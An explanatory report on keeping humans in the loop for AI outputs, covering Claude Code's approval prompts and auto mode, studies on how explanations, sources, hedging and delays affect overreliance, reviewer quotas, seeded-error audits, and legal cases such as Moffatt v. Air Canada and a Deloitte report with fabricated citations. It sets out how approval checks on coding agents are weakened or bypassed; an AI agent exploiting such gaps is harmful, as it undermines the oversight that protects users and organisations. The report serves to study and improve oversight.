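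Many users skip permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of those who use the command-line version have written a standing rule that approves some commands in advance. Even a rule that approves only Python programs lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

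These choices reduce the protection that approval gives. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they see an approval request, and a quarter of sessions show no approval requests, people catch only about 10% overall. This estimate is rough because it combines an experiment with ordinary use. Still, a less strict control that people leave on could easily protect them better.

Looser limits may also bring benefits. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most active programmers may have been the ones who adopted it. An organisation that requires approval for everything agents do gives up some of that extra work, and its staff may turn to tools it doesn't control.

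It therefore makes sense to restrict the few actions that could do lasting harm more tightly than those that are easy to undo. In auto mode, users can't approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. They have to leave the mode or run the command themselves. An organisation's administrators can also choose the default mode or turn auto mode off. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's customer account, uses auto mode for all of his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

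## Getting users to check: interfaces, incentives and legal duties

Spending limits and backups don't catch false sentences in an AI-written report, so someone still has to check it. Designers and employers have tried many ways to get people to check. A good measure helps people reject wrong outputs without also making them reject right ones, and many measures fail to do this. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the measures improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, so experts may respond differently.

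### Explanations

Designers hoped that showing people a system's reasons would help them notice the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three tasks. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or a short argument.

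On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. They tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong.

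In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a case where explanations do help. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

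In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes it reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy, so people were not simply rejecting more suggestions. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the pay for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

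### Weighing the cost of a check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. An example with made-up times shows how this could produce all their results. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of mazes, a check finds every error, and a wrong answer is as unwelcome as losing 150 seconds. Accepting every suggestion is then as unwelcome as losing an average of 30 seconds per maze.

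| Maze | Time to check | Average cost of accepting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no explanation | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | Check |
| Large, no explanation | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | Accept |
| Large, highlighted path | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | Check |
| Large, path in words | 80 seconds | 30 seconds | Accept |
| Large, no explanation, higher pay | 90 seconds | 100 seconds | Check |

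This account also explains why explanations improved accuracy so little in the earlier study. Following an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanations did not make checking easier.

Effort alone doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong answers. An explanation can also make an answer seem more likely to be right. If it lowers someone's estimate of the error rate from 20% to 10%, accepting the answer seems to waste only 15 seconds on average, so even a 20-second check no longer looks worthwhile. Explanations are therefore most useful when their mistakes are easy to see, and mistakes in a chatbot's fluent paragraph are seldom as obvious as a line through a wall.

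*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the later research similarly, saying that explanations reduce overreliance when something forces people to engage with them, when people have an outside reason to care, or when reading them is easier than doing the task. It adds that most of this research is about choosing between right and wrong answers, and much less is about writing with AI.

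### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding explanations and source links to AI answers based on GPT-4o's responses. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, chosen because most people get them wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The last two columns show how often participants would be right if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% column is a projection that assumes people would treat right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

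| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Participants right (AI right 50%) | Participants right (AI right 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Showing only sources reduced both overreliance and underreliance, while showing only explanations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. The best display depends on how accurate the system is and how much harm its errors do. If the AI were right 90% of the time, showing both sources and explanations would give the most correct answers, but people would accept more of the AI's wrong answers than if they saw only sources.

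Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers point out that fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

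Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance, and in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. Like the blue line in the maze, this would help readers check an answer, but it would only reveal errors that contradict something else in the answer.

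### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in words. In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, half of them wrong. For two of those groups, half of the answers opened with doubt, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but...").

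| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. Even so, people with no AI did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which may discourage companies from adopting it.

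The researchers added expressions of doubt at random, whether or not the answer was right, so the group averages combine helpful and harmful effects. Within the first-person group, doubt about an answer raised users' accuracy by about 8 points if the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points if it was right. Expressing doubt therefore helps on balance only when the chance that an answer is wrong is roughly 30% or higher. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would make users less accurate by doubting its answers at random. It needs to direct its doubt at the answers that are likely to be wrong, and many models are poor at identifying them.

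### Making people think first

Some interfaces make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

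On average, the three kinds of delay reduced the share of wrong ingredient suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient barely changed, at 56% without a delay and 57% with one. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, so with a delay people rejected more wrong suggestions but also underrelied more on correct ones. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer making people decide first.

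People who faced a delay rated the system as more complex. They also liked it slightly less (3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. But people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that picks the interface with the best user ratings may pick one that encourages overreliance. The delays mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

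The AI in this experiment only named an ingredient, so the effect could be quite different for someone reading a long answer from a chatbot. Deciding first is also impractical when the user wants the AI to write a ten-page report, though the user could still note what they expect the main figures to be before opening the report.

### Warnings and training

The easiest measure is a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial on clinical decisions in which such notices failed. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that also found warning labels may be a weak safeguard. The cost-benefit account would predict this, because a notice that appears beside every answer doesn't help anyone tell good answers from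 bad ones or make checking easier.

AI companies have been dropping their medical disclaimers, as O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told him that removing the disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more.

Training seems more promising, but trained people can still be misled. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice available to some of the physicians, and this group did significantly worse than the rest. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

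Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though these people may also differ from others in other ways. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested short lessons in a randomised trial, reported in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*. The trial measured whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions, so it can't show whether they would check the answers.

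Lessons might work better if they taught specific habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people who used a language model containing planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task, while the more careful users read the task closely first.

### When the job rewards not checking

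An employer can cancel out all of this by setting a quota that leaves too little time for checking. Suppose a clerk sends letters that an AI has drafted. Each takes 6 minutes with a glance at the draft, or 10 minutes with a proper check. In an eight-hour day with a quota of 60 letters, the clerk can properly check at most 30 of them (30 × 10 + 30 × 6 = 480 minutes). Warnings and training can't get the rest checked, because the clerk has no time left to do it.

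Checking may also be good for the company but bad for the clerk. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a check catches 80% of those, and an uncaught error takes the company 200 minutes to repair. A 4-minute check then saves the company an average of 8 minutes of repairs. But if another department does the repairs, the clerk spends 4 minutes on each check and saves no time.

Paying for accuracy helps somewhat, as it did in the maze study and in the puzzle and film experiments, but it's hard to do when nobody knows which letters were wrong. It is simpler to count checking as part of the work and lower the quota to 48. Ibrahim and colleagues note that organisations can encourage overreliance by treating AI systems as authoritative, which signals to staff that oversight is unnecessary. A quota that leaves no time for checking sends the same signal.

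The company also needs to know whether clerks are checking the letters. It could audit a sample, but errors are so rare that chance could easily hide the difference between a clerk who checks properly and one who never checks. Among 100 letters, the first would let through about one serious error and the second about five.

Seeded errors give a clearer result. The software plants known mistakes in a few draft letters and holds those letters back if the clerk misses the mistakes. Of 20 planted mistakes, the careful clerk would catch about 16 and the other clerk almost none. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags, because a screener may go a very long time without seeing a real weapon.

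The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's real ones, or clerks will learn to spot only the fakes. The company should also count the good drafts each clerk rejects, since a clerk who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake. This report's case for planting mistakes in AI-written text rests on arithmetic and airport practice, so an employer should try it on a small scale first.

### Responsibility for unchecked errors

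In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a customer should have checked what a company's chatbot told him. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. But a page linked from its reply said the airline did not give the discount after travel.

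Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and that he could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. In February 2024 a tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning makes practical sense, because the airline could correct the chatbot once, while every customer would have to check it separately.

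Professional firms have less excuse, because clients pay them partly for their care. In 2025 Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist, which anyone who looked up the references would have found. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. This was a settlement between a firm and its client, so it sets no legal rule.

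The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Three of its articles deal with checking:

- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using the system what it is for, how accurate it is and when it may fail.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
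- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as machinery. Most office chatbots are not high-risk, so the three articles would not normally cover one used for a consultant's report or an airline's customer service.

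Article 13 could help people check, because they can't judge when a check is worthwhile without knowing how often a system fails. Article 14's provision on automation bias looks weaker. Flawed advice still misled the physicians after their course, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight say it can protect the company more than the public. The company has a person approve the system's output, but that person can't realistically catch its errors and gets the blame when one does harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

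Considerable evidence supports this objection. Trained physicians did worse with flawed advice, and paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The clerk with a quota of 60 letters would be responsible for all of them but have time to check only half.

But removing the reviewer would let through the errors that people do catch. In the experiment with sources, people rejected nearly a third of the wrong answers when they could see links. The AI Act also puts some of the burden on companies. Developers must make oversight possible, and organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

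An organisation can test whether its reviewers are an effective safeguard by planting errors in their work and measuring how many they catch under normal working conditions. If the AI makes a serious error in 5% of cases and reviewers catch a fifth of those, 4% of all cases will still contain a serious error after review. The organisation should then give reviewers more time or better evidence, or limit what the system does, before holding reviewers responsible for the result.
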